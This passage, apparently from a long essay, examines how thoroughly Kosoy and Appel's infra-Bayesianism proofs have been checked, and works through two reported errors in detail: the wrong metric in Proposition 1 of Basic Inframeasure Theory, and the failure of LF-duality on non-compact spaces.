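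Kosoy corrected Shah on what was new in the theory. Others had already used sets of probabilities in decision theory, and the sequence's contribution was to combine them with reinforcement learning. Shah conceded the point. He had also asked why the agent should plan for the worst case, and the answer included a then-unpublished theorem about performance guarantees. The exchange made that theorem public but didn't test any earlier proof.

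The written explainers cover even less of the mathematics. adamShimi's guide, the most thorough of the early ones, leaves some of the proofs unexplained. Thomas Larsen's explainer from May 2022 takes 18 minutes to read and deals with realizability and decision theory. Matolcsi recommends it partly because it includes a Newcomb-like problem, transparent Newcomb, that infra-Bayesianism gets wrong. Filan's questions show that Kosoy and Appel had already discussed this difficulty in the original posts, so Larsen's counterexample isn't an independent discovery of an error, though it does suggest that he understood the theory well enough to find its limits.

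Lorxus's *Untangling Infrabayesianism* (2023) looks more demanding, with about 12,000 words and, according to its title, "lots of math". It has 22 comments, more than *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. Lorxus probably had to work through many definitions to write an explainer that long. But a writer can copy a theorem correctly without reconstructing its proof, so the length alone doesn't show how much checking Lorxus did.

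Other readers gave up earlier. One said that they had repeatedly failed to get through explanations of infra-Bayesianism, and asked whether they could understand it without first learning topology and measure theory. Another argued that the infinite reward for wrong predictions simply builds in the desired answer. After Kosoy replied, this critic decided that the two disagreed too deeply about philosophy for a close study of the theory to be worthwhile. In 2022, more than a year and a half after the first posts went up, Filan told Kosoy that many people seemed to be putting off reading the posts because they looked "a bit mathy".

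### People who studied with Kosoy

Matolcsi was better placed to check the proofs than almost anyone else. He had a background in pure mathematics and spent three and a half months as a fellow at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. His mentor was Kosoy, whom he thanks for answering his questions throughout.

He says he spent three months reading and thinking about infra-Bayesianism, but he doesn't claim to have verified any particular theorem. His main complaint is that the theory has few results. He found plenty of definitions and theory-building and some conjectures, but very rarely a desirable property that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and was false or unproven for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. This criticism doesn't bear on whether the existing proofs are correct.

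The review is more informative about how hard the proofs would be to check. Matolcsi says that infra-Bayesian physicalism routinely uses probability distributions over convex sets of distributions over sets of sets of computations. He found even the simplest toy example a huge struggle to calculate. He also wasn't fully convinced that the theory's treatment of Occam's razor was free of sleight of hand. That doubt concerns a mostly informal argument, but a trained mathematician with regular access to the main author couldn't resolve it in three months.

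Matolcsi did derive at least one consequence himself. Agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism can't prefer that a computation not run, however unpleasant it is. This restriction is called the monotonicity principle. In April 2023 he published an argument that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle, given a fairly natural extra assumption. He had to work with the theory to do this, so his judgment of it carries more weight than that of the writer of a typical explainer, but mainly for the part he used.

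Kosoy thanked him for a detailed review and replied to selected points. The discussion below the review was mostly about whether the theory is useful and how it handles Newcomb's problem, but it also led to a correction of one of Kosoy's own comments. She had argued that we perhaps shouldn't expect agents to succeed in transparent Newcomb, and said that infra-Bayesian physicalism had made this clearer to her. Her spouse, Marcus, pointed out that she had mischaracterised physicalism, because a physicalist agent would take only box B in a straightforward repeated version of the problem. Kosoy agreed, added a correction, and gave two more complicated problems in which the agent would still depart from the ideal policy.

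So Kosoy has at least one reader at home who knows physicalism well enough to catch her mistakes. Marcus isn't independent of her, as a referee would be, but his correction was substantive and she accepted it. He made it in private, and we know of it only because Kosoy mentioned it. There may well be others that neither author has mentioned.

Matolcsi doesn't name them, but he met several other people with pure mathematics backgrounds who took up infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical approach to alignment available. Yegreg, who posted from a SERI MATS research sprint in February 2023, later wrote a post (a 43-minute read) on quantum mechanics in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a subject Kosoy had only sketched for Filan. To write about the bridge transform at that length, Yegreg presumably spent a long time with its definition, though not necessarily with the proofs of its properties.

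### Attempts to find more readers

Kosoy and Appel have tried hard to get more people to learn the theory. Appel's exercises, which lead the reader to reinvent a good part of it, are probably the most promising attempt for getting the proofs checked. Appel recommended them over the old posts, partly because people learn and remember more by proving things themselves.

Exercises could also check the proofs better than ordinary reading does, because the solver re-derives a small result without starting with the original argument in mind. But a mistaken definition can still carry over into the exercise.

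Appel needed people to work through the whole set of exercises to find out whether the difficulty was right, but described the feedback as "a bit sparse". The proposed remedy was to release the exercises gradually and have a group work through them together. The first part came out in September 2022 and has 62 points and 10 comments. LessWrong's tag page lists no second part.

The group readthrough of the original sequence left even less evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa had offered it on Discord, but no post on the tag page describes it. Any discussion would have taken place in a chat server, so the public record doesn't show whether nobody came or a few people spent weeks going through every lemma.

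Other efforts were aimed at a wider audience. In March 2022 a job advert asked for someone to help communicate the theory, and a series of videos for beginners followed in September. The advert has 130 points and the videos have 140, compared with 111 for the original introduction, which suggests that people wanted an easier introduction. In September 2023 Lorxus entered a piece for the ALTER Prize, which supported work on Kosoy's research agenda. It has 11 points and no comments. An online course in learning theory, announced in January 2025, has 33 comments.

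Most of this outreach leads people away from the 2020 proofs. The notice on the introduction sends newcomers to Gelb, and Appel described the alternative to the exercises as "slogging through the old posts". Matolcsi advises new researchers to attempt the underlying problems themselves before spending months on the details of *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. This is sensible advice for learning the subject, but it means that more people can come to understand infra-Bayesianism without anyone else checking Section 2.2.

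### Lower bounds

The table gives the minimum number of people the evidence supports for each kind of checking. A person counts if they checked any part of the theory in that way, so none of the figures is a count of people who checked all the proofs.

| Kind of checking | At least | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote out detailed proofs | 1 | Appel |
| Reviewed the co-author's finished proofs | 0 | Kosoy very likely did, but the record doesn't show which ones |
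| Studied the theory for months with an author's help | 1 | Matolcsi; probably Yegreg and others |
| Read or explained parts of it closely from outside | 5 | Filan, Wentworth, Shah, adamShimi, Larsen |
| Found a mathematical error from outside | 1 | harfe, who reported the wrong metric in the first technical post |
| Re-derived results in full | 1 | Gelb, for credal sets |
| Refereed the proof posts | 0 | – |
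| Checked a proof by machine | 0 | – |

The true numbers are probably higher in several rows. Kosoy must have read much of what Appel wrote, and it would be surprising if none of her students had gone through a proof in detail. But the evidence doesn't establish that anyone other than the authors has read any 2020 proof post in full. harfe and Gelb come closest, because an error report and a re-derivation both require engaging with particular steps.

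People may have read the proofs even though the comment sections are empty. A reader who follows every step has nothing to report, and one who gives up usually doesn't say so. A reader who gets stuck can ask on Discord or email Kosoy, as she invited people to do in both interviews.

A lack of reported errors is also only weak evidence that the proofs are correct. LBIT has one comment, and its version of LF-duality had a gap. Suppose a careful reader has a 30 percent chance of spotting a particular error and reports half of the errors they spot. Each reader then has a 15 percent chance of reporting it, so three independent readers would all miss it or leave it unreported about 61 percent of the time. If we thought beforehand that there was an even chance of such an error, three readers reporting nothing should lower that only to about 38 percent. Ten such readers reporting nothing would lower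 it to about 16 percent.

These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why the number of readers matters so much. For most of the 2020 proofs, we can't establish that even three outsiders read them carefully, so the lack of complaints should hardly change anyone's confidence in them.

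## The wrong metric in the first technical post

In January 2024, almost three and a half years after *Basic Inframeasure Theory* went online, a reader who posts as harfe reported that its Proposition 1 was false and gave a function for which it fails. Kosoy and Appel had chosen the wrong metric for the distance between measures. The main results hold once the metric is replaced, but at least one of the proof posts still contains steps written for the old one.

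### What Proposition 1 claimed

Proposition 1 starts with a payoff function f, which is continuous on a compact space X and has values between 0 and 1. It turns f into a functional, a rule that gives a number to every pair (m, b):

f⁺(m, b) = m(f) + b

The worst-case expectation of f is the lowest value of f⁺ over the set. Kosoy and Appel claimed that f⁺ is a positive functional, meaning it is linear, nonnegative on sa-measures, and continuous on the space of all pairs (m, b), where m is any finite signed measure and b is any real number.

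f⁺ is clearly linear, and the condition on b ensures that f⁺ is never negative on sa-measures. Continuity is harder to prove because it depends on what it means for two signed measures to be close.

When a reader asked why the post uses signed measures, Appel replied that enlarging a set requires them. In the coin example, the sa-measure with −0.70 on tails and b = 0.70 can be added to the distribution that gives heads 0.30 and tails 0.70. The result is an a-measure with 0.30 on heads, nothing on tails and b = 0.70. Its value is higher by 0.70 × (1 − f(tails)), which is never negative, so it belongs in the enlarged set. Adding a-measures to the distribution could never produce this result, because they can't take mass away from tails.

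The original post measured closeness with the KR-metric, which is the largest difference between the values that two measures give to the same function, among functions with slope at most 1. If the measures have different totals, the size of the functions must also be limited, because otherwise adding a constant to a function could make the difference arbitrarily large. A commenter noted that this is also called the Wasserstein metric. For two probability distributions, it is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is mass times distance moved.

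This is a sensible distance for probability distributions. Unit masses at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are at distances 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 from a unit mass at 1, so they approach it. Under total variation distance, which compares the mass in each place, they would never get closer. That would be bad for a theory in which no hypothesis has to match the world perfectly.

### The cube root

The function in harfe's counterexample is f(x) = x^(1/3) on the interval from 0 to 1. The comment doesn't include measures that show the failure, but they are easy to construct. For each n, let

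mₙ = n^(1/3) × (unit mass at 1/n − unit mass at 0)

A function of slope at most 1 changes by at most 1/n between these two points, so mₙ gives it a value of at most n^(1/3) × 1/n = n^(−2/3). The function g(x) = x attains this bound, so the KR-distance between mₙ and the zero measure is exactly n^(−2/3), which tends to 0. But the cube root of 1/n is n^(−1/3), so mₙ(f) = n^(1/3) × n^(−1/3) = 1 for every n.

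| n | The measure mₙ | KR-distance from zero | mₙ(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 at 0.001 and −10 at 0 | 0.01 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 at 0.000001 and −100 at 0 | 0.0001 | 100 × 0.01 = 1 |

If f⁺ were continuous, its values on the pairs (mₙ, 0) would have to approach its value on (0, 0), which is 0. They stay at 1, so Proposition 1 is false for the KR-metric.

The cube root works because it gets arbitrarily steep near 0. The square root would also work, with n^(1/2) in place of n^(1/3). If f has bounded slope, then closeness in the KR-metric controls m(f), and the proposition holds. It holds for no other functions, because when a unit mass moves from one point to another, a functional that is continuous in the KR-metric can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. On a finite space every function has bounded slope, so the error can't occur there.

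### Why sa-measures escape

In the same comment, harfe wrote that the functional should still be continuous on the set of sa-measures. That is right, and it makes the error much less serious, since infradistributions contain only sa-measures.

To turn mₙ into an sa-measure, we have to pair it with a b at least as large as its negative mass, which is n^(1/3). So b must be at least 10 for n = 1,000 and at least 100 for n = 1,000,000. Since the b terms grow without limit, the pairs don't converge and are not a counterexample.

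The comment doesn't prove that every other sequence is harmless, but there is a short proof. Suppose a sequence of sa-measures converges in the KR-metric. Its b terms converge, so they are bounded, and they bound the negative masses. The totals mₙ(1) also converge, because a constant function has slope 0, so the positive masses are bounded too. We can replace f with a function g that is close to f everywhere and has bounded slope. The integrals of g converge because the sequence converges in the KR-metric, and the bound on the masses keeps the error from replacing f small.

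For the cube root, let g(x) = 100x up to x = 0.001 and let g equal the cube root after that. The slope of g is at most 100, and g is never more than 0.04 away from f. If two signed measures have total positive and negative mass of at most 5 each, their values for f differ by at most

5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 + 100 × (KR-distance between them)

which is below 0.5 once the distance is below 0.001. Starting the straight line closer to 0 makes the first two terms as small as we like, although the measures then have to be closer together before the last term is small. The argument fails for the measures mₙ because no fixed number bounds their mass.

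It also shows that a sequence of sa-measures converges in the KR-metric exactly when it converges in the weak topology, meaning that the integral of every bounded continuous function converges. The same sets of sa-measures are closed under both, and the same sets are compact. An infradistribution therefore remains an infradistribution after the change.

Probability distributions are safer still, since their total mass is always 1. Gelb uses the KR-metric for them in her proof section on credal sets, to argue that a small change of policy makes only a small change to the distribution over infinite histories. Two histories that agree up to time T are at most γ^T apart, where γ is between 0 and 1. If two policies agree up to time T, the expectations of a function of slope at most 1 can therefore differ by at most γ^T, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and T = 50. Gelb tests only such functions,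 which is enough because the KR-metric induces the weak topology on probability distributions. The mistake in 2020 was probably to apply this familiar fact to signed measures of any size.

### Completeness and the dual space

Two of harfe's other points concern the space of signed measures. The post called it a Banach space under the KR-norm. A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of size in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. As harfe pointed out, the signed measures have this property under total variation but should not have it under the KR-norm.

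To see why, add up pairs of unit masses. The first pair has 1 at 1/2 and −1 at 3/8, and each later pair halves both positions. The KR-sizes of the pairs are 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. After ten pairs, the remaining pairs together have a KR-size of at most 1/4,096, so the sums get arbitrarily close to one another. But a limit would need a mass of 1 at each of infinitely many points, which no finite signed measure has.

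The weak topology avoids this problem because the sums don't settle down in it. A continuous function can have the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on at the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and 0 at all the points with negative mass. Its integrals against the successive sums are 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grow without limit.

The dual space of C(X), the space of continuous functions on X, consists of all continuous linear functionals on C(X). Each functional is the integral against exactly one finite signed measure, so the post was right to treat functionals and measures as interchangeable. But the norm on the dual is total variation, the largest value the functional takes on functions between −1 and 1. Under this norm, the size of mₙ is 20 for n = 1,000 and 200 for n = 1,000,000, while its KR-size falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

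Infra-Bayesianism also needs to go in the other direction and recover payoff functions from continuous functionals on signed measures. The three notions of closeness differ on this:

| Notion of closeness | Do unit masses at 0.9, 0.99, … approach one at 1? | Payoff functions whose functional is continuous | Are there other continuous linear functionals on signed measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | No | All continuous ones | Yes, such as the mass at a single point |
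| KR-metric | Yes | Only those with bounded slope | No |
| Weak topology | Yes | All continuous ones | No |

Only the weak topology has both the convergence the theory needs and an exact match between functionals and continuous functions. Theorem 1 of the post proves half of this match, that every positive functional comes from some payoff function, up to a constant factor. This also holds under the KR-metric, but there the payoff functions all have bounded slope, so the cube root and many other continuous functions have no corresponding positive functional.

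### The repair and its date

In the current version of the post, Appel and Kosoy have replaced Definition 1, which introduced the KR-metric, with a note that weak convergence turned out to be the right concept. The main text uses the weak topology throughout. Proposition 1 is now true almost by definition, since weak convergence requires the integral of every continuous function to converge, and the cube root is continuous.

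The note has no date, although another edit in the same post is marked 28 August. In the notation section that harfe's comment describes, the signed measures form a Banach space under the KR-norm. That entry now describes a topological vector space with the weak topology, so the change was almost certainly made in or after January 2024, unless harfe was reading an outdated copy. The comment may have prompted the change, but the note doesn't mention harfe or otherwise explain the timing.

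The edit left other reported errors in place, so it doesn't show that anyone rechecked the whole post. Theorem 5 still describes h as real-valued, although harfe pointed out that the theorem also requires h to be −∞ for any function that takes values outside [0, 1]. The misspelt "sa-measure" and the unclosed bracket that other readers reported are also still there.

The new version also introduces a small problem by describing the weak topology in terms of which sequences converge. In a metric space, convergent sequences determine which sets are closed. But when X is infinite, no metric produces the weak topology on the whole space of signed measures, and a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences without being closed. Many of the proofs show that a set is closed by taking a sequence and finding its limit, so they need further justification.

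Sa-measures provide one. Around any sa-measure, we can restrict attention to pairs with bounded b and bounded total mass, where the KR-metric does produce the weak topology. The set of all sa-measures is also closed, because it consists of the pairs for which m(f) + b is at least 0 for every payoff function f. The closure of a set of sa-measures therefore contains only sa-measures, so sequences are enough after all.

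### Two proofs that still use the old metric

Section 1.2, which covers pushforwards, updates and mixtures, still uses the language of the KR-metric in places. For example, in the proof of Lemma 6, Appel writes that measures converge "in our metric" exactly when the integral of every continuous function converges. Appel uses the lemma to show that carrying measures from a space X to a space Y along a continuous function g is a continuous operation.

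With the KR-metric, both this step and the lemma are false, and harfe's function again gives a counterexample. Let g be the cube root, from the interval to itself. It moves the mass at 0.001 to 0.1 and leaves the mass at 0 in place, so the measure for n = 1,000 becomes 10 at 0.1 and −10 at 0. Its KR-size rises from 0.01 to 1. For n = 1,000,000, it rises from 0.0001 to 1. So the original measures approach zero, but their images don't. The comment doesn't mention this consequence.

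Using the weak topology fixes the lemma. The integral of f against the moved measure equals the integral of f∘g against the original one, where f∘g means applying g first and then f. Since f∘g is continuous, the second integral changes continuously with the measure. Appel's proof already contains this observation, so the only change needed is to remove the reference to a metric.

Proposition 11 needs more work. It states that a mixture of infinitely many infradistributions, with weights that add up to 1, is again an infradistribution. The proof that the mixed set is closed, which Appel calls a "nightmare", relies on distances in several places.

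The proof takes a sequence of points Mₙ in the mixed set that converges to a point M, and splits each Mₙ into one component from each infradistribution. Any bound on the b terms of the sequence also bounds those of the components, though the new bound may be weak. If b never exceeds 2 in the mixture, a component with weight 0.01 can have a b of up to 200. The components' masses are bounded in a similar way. These bounds are enough to choose a subsequence along which the components from each infradistribution converge. The proof must then show that M equals the mixture of these limits plus an sa-measure, which implies that M is in the mixed set.

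Appel's first step is to show that M is the weighted sum of the first j limits plus an sa-measure. The proof uses a norm to place M within 2ε of the set of such points, for every ε > 0. The weak topology has no norm, but we can prove this step by subtraction instead. Subtracting the first j weighted components from Mₙ leaves a weighted sum of sa-measures, which is itself an sa-measure. As n grows along the subsequence, this remainder converges to M minus the weighted sum of the first j limits. The set of sa-measures is closed, so that difference is also an sa-measure.

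The proof must also show that the partial sums can't approach two different points, P and Q, as j grows. Appel again argues with distances, but subtraction is again enough. Any later partial sum minus an earlier one is an sa-measure, so Q minus any partial sum is an sa-measure too. Following the partial sums that approach P then shows that Q − P is an sa-measure, and the same argument with the points exchanged shows that P − Q is one. If a pair (m, b) and its negative are both sa-measures, then b and −b are both at least 0, so b is 0 and m is zero. P and Q are therefore the same point.

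Alternatively, one can keep Appel's proof and specify that its distances are KR-distances. The KR-norm is still a norm on signed measures, and every convergent sequence in the proof consists of sa-measures, for which convergence in the KR-metric is equivalent to weak convergence. Proposition 11 holds either way, but readers have to supply the missing argument.

Some nearby results need no repair. The proof of Proposition 9, on pushing an infradistribution forward, bounds the masses before extracting a convergent subsequence, so it also works in the weak topology. Proposition 7, on rescaling, only multiplies pairs by a positive number and shifts b, which preserves closed sets under both notions of closeness. The distance that the post defines between infradistributions is also unaffected, because it compares their values for payoff functions and doesn't use the distance between measures.

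### LF-duality on compact spaces

LF-duality is the most important result in Section 1.1, so it matters whether the wrong metric damaged it. In the direction from functions to sets, the theorem turns h into the set of all pairs (m, b) that satisfy

m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff function f

This set has to be closed for the result to be an infradistribution. Each inequality defines a closed set in the weak topology because m(f) + b is continuous, so the pairs that satisfy all the inequalities also form a closed set.

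With the KR-metric, a single inequality could define a set that isn't closed. Suppose h gives the cube root the value 0.5. Every pair (mₙ, 0) satisfies the inequality for the cube root, since 1 is more than 0.5, but the pairs converge to (0, 0), which doesn't. The set defined by all the inequalities together is still closed. Since h(f) is never negative when f is a payoff function, the inequalities force every pair in that set to be an sa-measure, and for sa-measures the two notions of closeness agree.

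Going from sets to functions and back requires separating a closed convex set from a point outside it. A standard separation theorem supplies a linear functional that does this and is continuous on the whole space of pairs. In the weak topology, such a functional always comes from a continuous function on X, and if the set is upper complete, Theorem 1 turns it into a payoff function. The choice of metric therefore doesn't undermine LF-duality for compact spaces. The duality's failure on non-compact spaces was a separate problem.

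The same test works for the longer proofs about belief functions in Sections 2.1 to 2.3. A step that takes limits only among sa-measures (which include a-measures) can use either notion of closeness. A step that requires a functional or map to be continuous on all signed measures must use the weak topology.

### How independent harfe was

harfe appears to be a co-author of *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a post written under Kosoy's mentorship. If so, harfe had no part in writing the 2020 proofs but was closer to the project than an ordinary reader of the forum. The report then counts as a check by a mentee, and it shouldn't raise our estimate of how many strangers have read the proofs.

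The counterexample doesn't depend on harfe's relation to Kosoy, because anyone can verify the table of measures above with a calculator. Independence matters much more when a reader reports that a proof is correct, because we then have to rely on that reader's care and judgment.

Earlier readers had looked at the same few lines without reporting the error. Wentworth asked about Proposition 1 and discussed with Appel whether f⁺ is linear and how the definition of a positive functional relates to the usual one, but neither mentioned continuity. The reader who identified the KR-metric as the Wasserstein metric didn't question its use either. Any proof of Proposition 1 for the KR-metric must have contained a false step, and no one is known to have reported one before harfe.

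harfe's comment is about the definitions and theorem statements in the main post. It doesn't mention Lemma 6 or Proposition 11, where the old metric also caused trouble, so it isn't evidence that harfe had checked Section 1.2.

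## The duality theorem that failed on non-compact spaces

Alexander Appel reported the failure in *Infra-Topology*, which LessWrong dates to 22 April 2022, sixteen months after LBIT extended LF-duality to Polish spaces. Appel had used the wrong topology in the LBIT proof, and admitted to having been "kinda sloppy". The mistake was about which payoff functions count as close to each other, unlike the KR-metric error, which was about measures. The topology error is the largest that Kosoy or Appel has reported in their own work, but it did less damage to LBIT's theorem than Appel's account suggests.

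### A functional that no set represents

Appel's counterexample uses the natural numbers. A payoff function there is any bounded sequence of real numbers, since LBIT no longer restricts payoffs to between 0 and 1. The functional is

L(f) = lim inf f(n)

L(f) is the lowest value that f keeps coming close to, however far out we go. It is the limit, as n grows, of the infimum of f over all numbers from n onwards. If f alternates between 0.2 and 0.9 forever, L(f) is 0.2, and changing the first million payoffs doesn't change that.

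In *Infra-Topology*, Appel lists four basic properties of an inframeasure, which is an infradistribution without the requirement that the constants 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1. L has all four. L never falls when payoffs rise, because none of the infima fall. L gives the zero function the value 0 (Appel requires only that this value not be negative). L is also 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if two functions never differ by more than d, their values differ by at most d. This holds because the infima differ by at most d at every stage, so their limits do too.

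Finally, L is concave. For any ε > 0, f eventually stays above L(f) − ε and g eventually stays above L(g) − ε, so their average eventually stays above the average of L(f) and L(g), minus ε. The value of L at the average can be strictly larger than the average of L(f) and L(g). For example, L is 0 for both 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …, but their average is 1/2 everywhere, so L is 1/2 there.

Suppose that some set of a-measures represents L, so that L(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over the set. Since L(0) = 0 and m(0) = 0 for every m, the infimum of the b terms must be 0. The set therefore contains a pair (m, b) with b below 1/2. Let f_k be 0 on the numbers up to k and 1 on all later ones. L(f_k) is 1 for every k, because f_k is eventually 1. But m(f_k) is the mass that m places beyond k, which tends to 0 because the total mass is finite. For large enough k, m(f_k) is below 1/2, so m(f_k)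 + b is below 1, which contradicts L(f_k) = 1.

For example, let b be 0.4 and let m place mass 1/(n(n + 1)) on each integer n ≥ 1. The mass beyond k is 1/(k + 1), so for k = 9 the pair gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Any other set has the same problem, since the tails of all its measures shrink to 0.

### Where the proof went wrong

L does come from taking a minimum, but over objects that aren't measures in the usual sense. Each one gives mass 0 to every single number and mass 1 to the whole set. They are additive over finitely many disjoint sets, but not over infinitely many.

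In LBIT, Appel had argued for avoiding discontinuous payoff functions because they would bring in finitely additive measures, which Appel called "strange creatures". But every function on the natural numbers is continuous, so restricting payoffs to continuous functions doesn't keep these measures out.

Measures that are only finitely additive enter the proof at the step that turns a functional into a set. For each point above the functional's graph, the proof needs a plane that separates the point from the region on or below the graph. If that region is closed, the Hahn-Banach theorem supplies a plane that is continuous in the same topology. LBIT uses the topology in which the distance between two payoff functions is their largest difference anywhere. In that topology, some continuous planes correspond to measures that are only finitely additive, so a separating plane doesn't necessarily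 give an ordinary a-measure.

The strict topology works. A sequence of functions converges strictly if it converges uniformly on every compact set and a single bound holds for all the functions. On the natural numbers, the compact sets are the finite ones, so the functions f_k converge strictly to 0 even though each has a maximum of 1.

Without the common bound, even an ordinary probability distribution would fail to be continuous. The functions (k + 1)f_k still converge to 0 on every finite set, but the measure from the example gives each of them the value (k + 1) × 1/(k + 1) = 1.

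In the strict topology, the points (f_k, 1) on the graph of L converge to (0, 1), which lies above the graph because L(0) is 0. The region on or below the graph is therefore not closed, so the separation theorem doesn't apply.

Appel had not heard of the strict topology when writing LBIT, and found it hard to work with. Adding the limits of all sequences to a set may not be enough to close it. A functional might also preserve the limits of all strictly convergent sequences without being continuous, though Appel wasn't sure that this happens. Using functional analysis papers from the 1980s, Appel still proved that a set is compact in the strict topology exactly when every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set.

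### Respect for decreasing limits

The repair adds one condition, which Appel calls Antiscott-continuity. It requires that when payoff functions decrease to a limit, their expectations decrease to the expectation of that limit. The limit has to be pointwise, since otherwise even a point mass would fail the condition. Appel coined the name because the condition reverses Scott-continuity, a notion from domain theory about increasing limits.

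Under the repaired theorem, a functional with the four basic properties comes from a set of a-measures exactly when it is Antiscott-continuous. L is not Antiscott-continuous, because the functions f_k decrease to 0 while L(f_k) stays at 1.

Every functional that comes from a set must meet the condition. Suppose fₙ decreases to f, and choose a pair (m, b) from the set that comes within ε of the worst case for f. The integrals m(fₙ) decrease to m(f), so the worst case for fₙ is eventually at most 2ε above the worst case for f. It can't be lower than the worst case for f, because fₙ is never below f. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the worst case for fₙ converges to the worst case for f.

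The converse is harder, and its full proof is in the 115 pages that Appel hasn't posted. But on the natural numbers, a standard theorem is enough. Suppose ψ has the four basic properties and respects decreasing limits. Take payoff functions g₁, g₂, … that share a bound and converge to g at every number, and let Gₙ be the supremum of gₙ and all later functions. The functions Gₙ decrease to g, so ψ(Gₙ) decreases to ψ(g). Since ψ(gₙ) is at most ψ(Gₙ), ψ(gₙ) can't stay above ψ(g) by a fixed amount.

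The region on or below the graph of ψ therefore contains the limits of its bounded sequences. On this space, the Krein-Šmulian theorem implies that a convex region with this property is closed in a topology whose continuous linear functionals all come from ordinary measures. The separation step then works, so the repaired theorem holds on the space where the counterexample arose.

### Compact spaces need no extra condition

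On a compact space, the new condition always holds because of Dini's theorem. Under this theorem, if continuous functions fₙ on a compact space decrease at every point to a continuous function f, they converge uniformly. The proof uses the fact that, for any tolerance ε > 0, the points where fₙ is at least ε above f form a closed set that can only shrink as n grows. Every point eventually leaves this set, and on a compact space, shrinking closed sets with no common point must eventually be empty. From then on, fₙ is less than ε above f everywhere.

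If the functional is 1-Lipschitz, the expectations are also less than ε apart. The August 2020 definition instead requires uniform continuity, which also makes the expectations converge. L therefore has no counterpart on a compact space, so the counterexample does not affect the August 2020 duality theorem.

The natural numbers become compact if we place each n (starting from 1) at the point 1/n and add a point at 0 for infinity. A continuous payoff function f must then converge to its value at infinity, so L(f) is that value, and a point mass at the added point represents L. The functions f_k also no longer decrease to 0, because each of them is 1 at the added point.

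*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) works largely on compact Polish spaces and uses the mirror-image functionals from infra-Bayesian physicalism. For these functionals, the relevant limits are increasing, a case Dini's theorem also covers.

### Five forms of continuity

Respecting decreasing limits guarantees that a set of a-measures exists, but the set may still be too large to work with. The worst case over all probability distributions on the natural numbers, inf f(n), is again an example, because it respects decreasing limits but not increasing ones. The functions that are 1 up to k and 0 afterwards increase to the constant 1 as k grows, but each has infimum 0, while the constant 1 has infimum 1.

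Appel's main theorem about such functionals, the Continuity-Compactness theorem, connects the size of the set to continuity. For a functional with the four basic properties, the following are equivalent:

- For every bound B and tolerance ε, there is a compact set outside which changes to the payoffs alter the expectation by at most ε, as long as the payoffs stay between −B and B.
- The functional comes from a set of a-measures and respects increasing limits.
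- The functional is continuous in the strict topology.
- The functional comes from a set of a-measures and preserves the limits of strictly convergent sequences.
- The functional comes from a set of a-measures, and for every bound on b, the minimal a-measures within that bound have a compact closure in the weak topology.

The theorem shows that the compact-set condition, which had looked like a technical patch for Polish spaces, is equivalent to continuity. One can therefore verify whichever form is easiest.

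For real-valued payoffs, respecting increasing limits implies respecting decreasing ones. If fₙ decreases to f, then 2f − fₙ increases to f. Since f is the average of fₙ and 2f − fₙ, concavity makes ψ(f) at least the average of ψ(fₙ) and ψ(2f − fₙ). Because ψ(2f − fₙ) rises to ψ(f), ψ(fₙ) must fall to ψ(f). By the repaired duality theorem, any concave functional of this kind that respects increasing limits therefore has a set of a-measures.

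This argument doesn't work if payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, because 2f − fₙ can fall outside that range. Appel says some of the five equivalences then fail. Strict continuity is still equivalent to having a set of a-measures and respecting increasing limits.

### What survives of LBIT's theorem

The counterexample refutes a duality theorem that assumes only the four basic properties. Theorem 1 of LBIT also requires compact almost-support, which L doesn't have. The functions f_k and 0 agree on the first k numbers, but their values under L differ by 1, so no finite set accounts for nearly all of L's behaviour. L is therefore not an infradistribution by LBIT's definition.

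It wasn't an inframeasure under the March 2021 definition either. By Appel's account, *Inframeasures and Domain Theory* required Scott-continuity, which L also lacks.

The extra condition in LBIT is enough to make the theorem true, and the missing argument is short. Suppose h meets LBIT's conditions. By the Hahn-Banach theorem, applied with the ordinary distance between functions, there are enough planes m(f) + b on or above the graph of h to recover h. Each m is nonnegative because h never falls when payoffs rise, but m might still be only finitely additive. We need to show that m has almost no mass outside some compact set.

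Pick a large number N. Compact almost-support provides a compact set C such that changing payoffs outside C, while keeping them between −N and N, changes h by at most 1. Let g be any continuous function between 0 and 1 that is 0 on C. The function −N·g agrees with 0 on C, so h gives it a value of at least −1. The plane lies on or above the graph, so

−N·m(g) + b ≥ −1

and m(g) is at most (b + 1)/N. With b = 0.5 and N = 1,500, this is 0.001. We can make it as small as we like by increasing N, so nearly all of m's mass lies on a compact set. None of it can sit at infinity, and m is an ordinary measure.

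The other direction of Theorem 1 starts from a set of a-measures and separates points from sets in the space of measures. With the weak topology, this works as it does on compact spaces, so the problem doesn't arise. LBIT's Theorem 1 is therefore true, but its published proof was broken. The same argument works for the weaker compact-set condition of 2022, since it lets C depend on N. This proves one part of the Continuity-Compactness theorem without relying on the unposted proofs.

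### The definitions that changed

*Infra-Topology* replaces LBIT's definition of an inframeasure as well as its proof. Under the new definition, an inframeasure has the four basic properties and is continuous in the strict topology. Appel also allows one functional that assigns infinity to every payoff function. It corresponds to the empty set, and including it ensures that any two inframeasures have an intersection.

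The new definition is broader in one respect, because the compact set may now depend on a bound on the payoffs. Consider

ψ(f) = inf ( f(n) + n )

whose a-measures are a unit mass at each n, paired with b = n. If payoffs stay between −10 and 10, only the numbers from 0 to 20 matter, since anything further out has a value above 10 and the number 0 never does. But without a bound on the payoffs, no finite set is enough. However far out we go, a sufficiently large negative payoff there still changes the worst case by nearly its full amount. LBIT therefore excludes ψ, and the 2022 definition allows it.

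| Functional on the natural numbers | Has a set of a-measures? | Meets LBIT's conditions? | Meets the 2022 conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lim inf f(n) | No | No | No |
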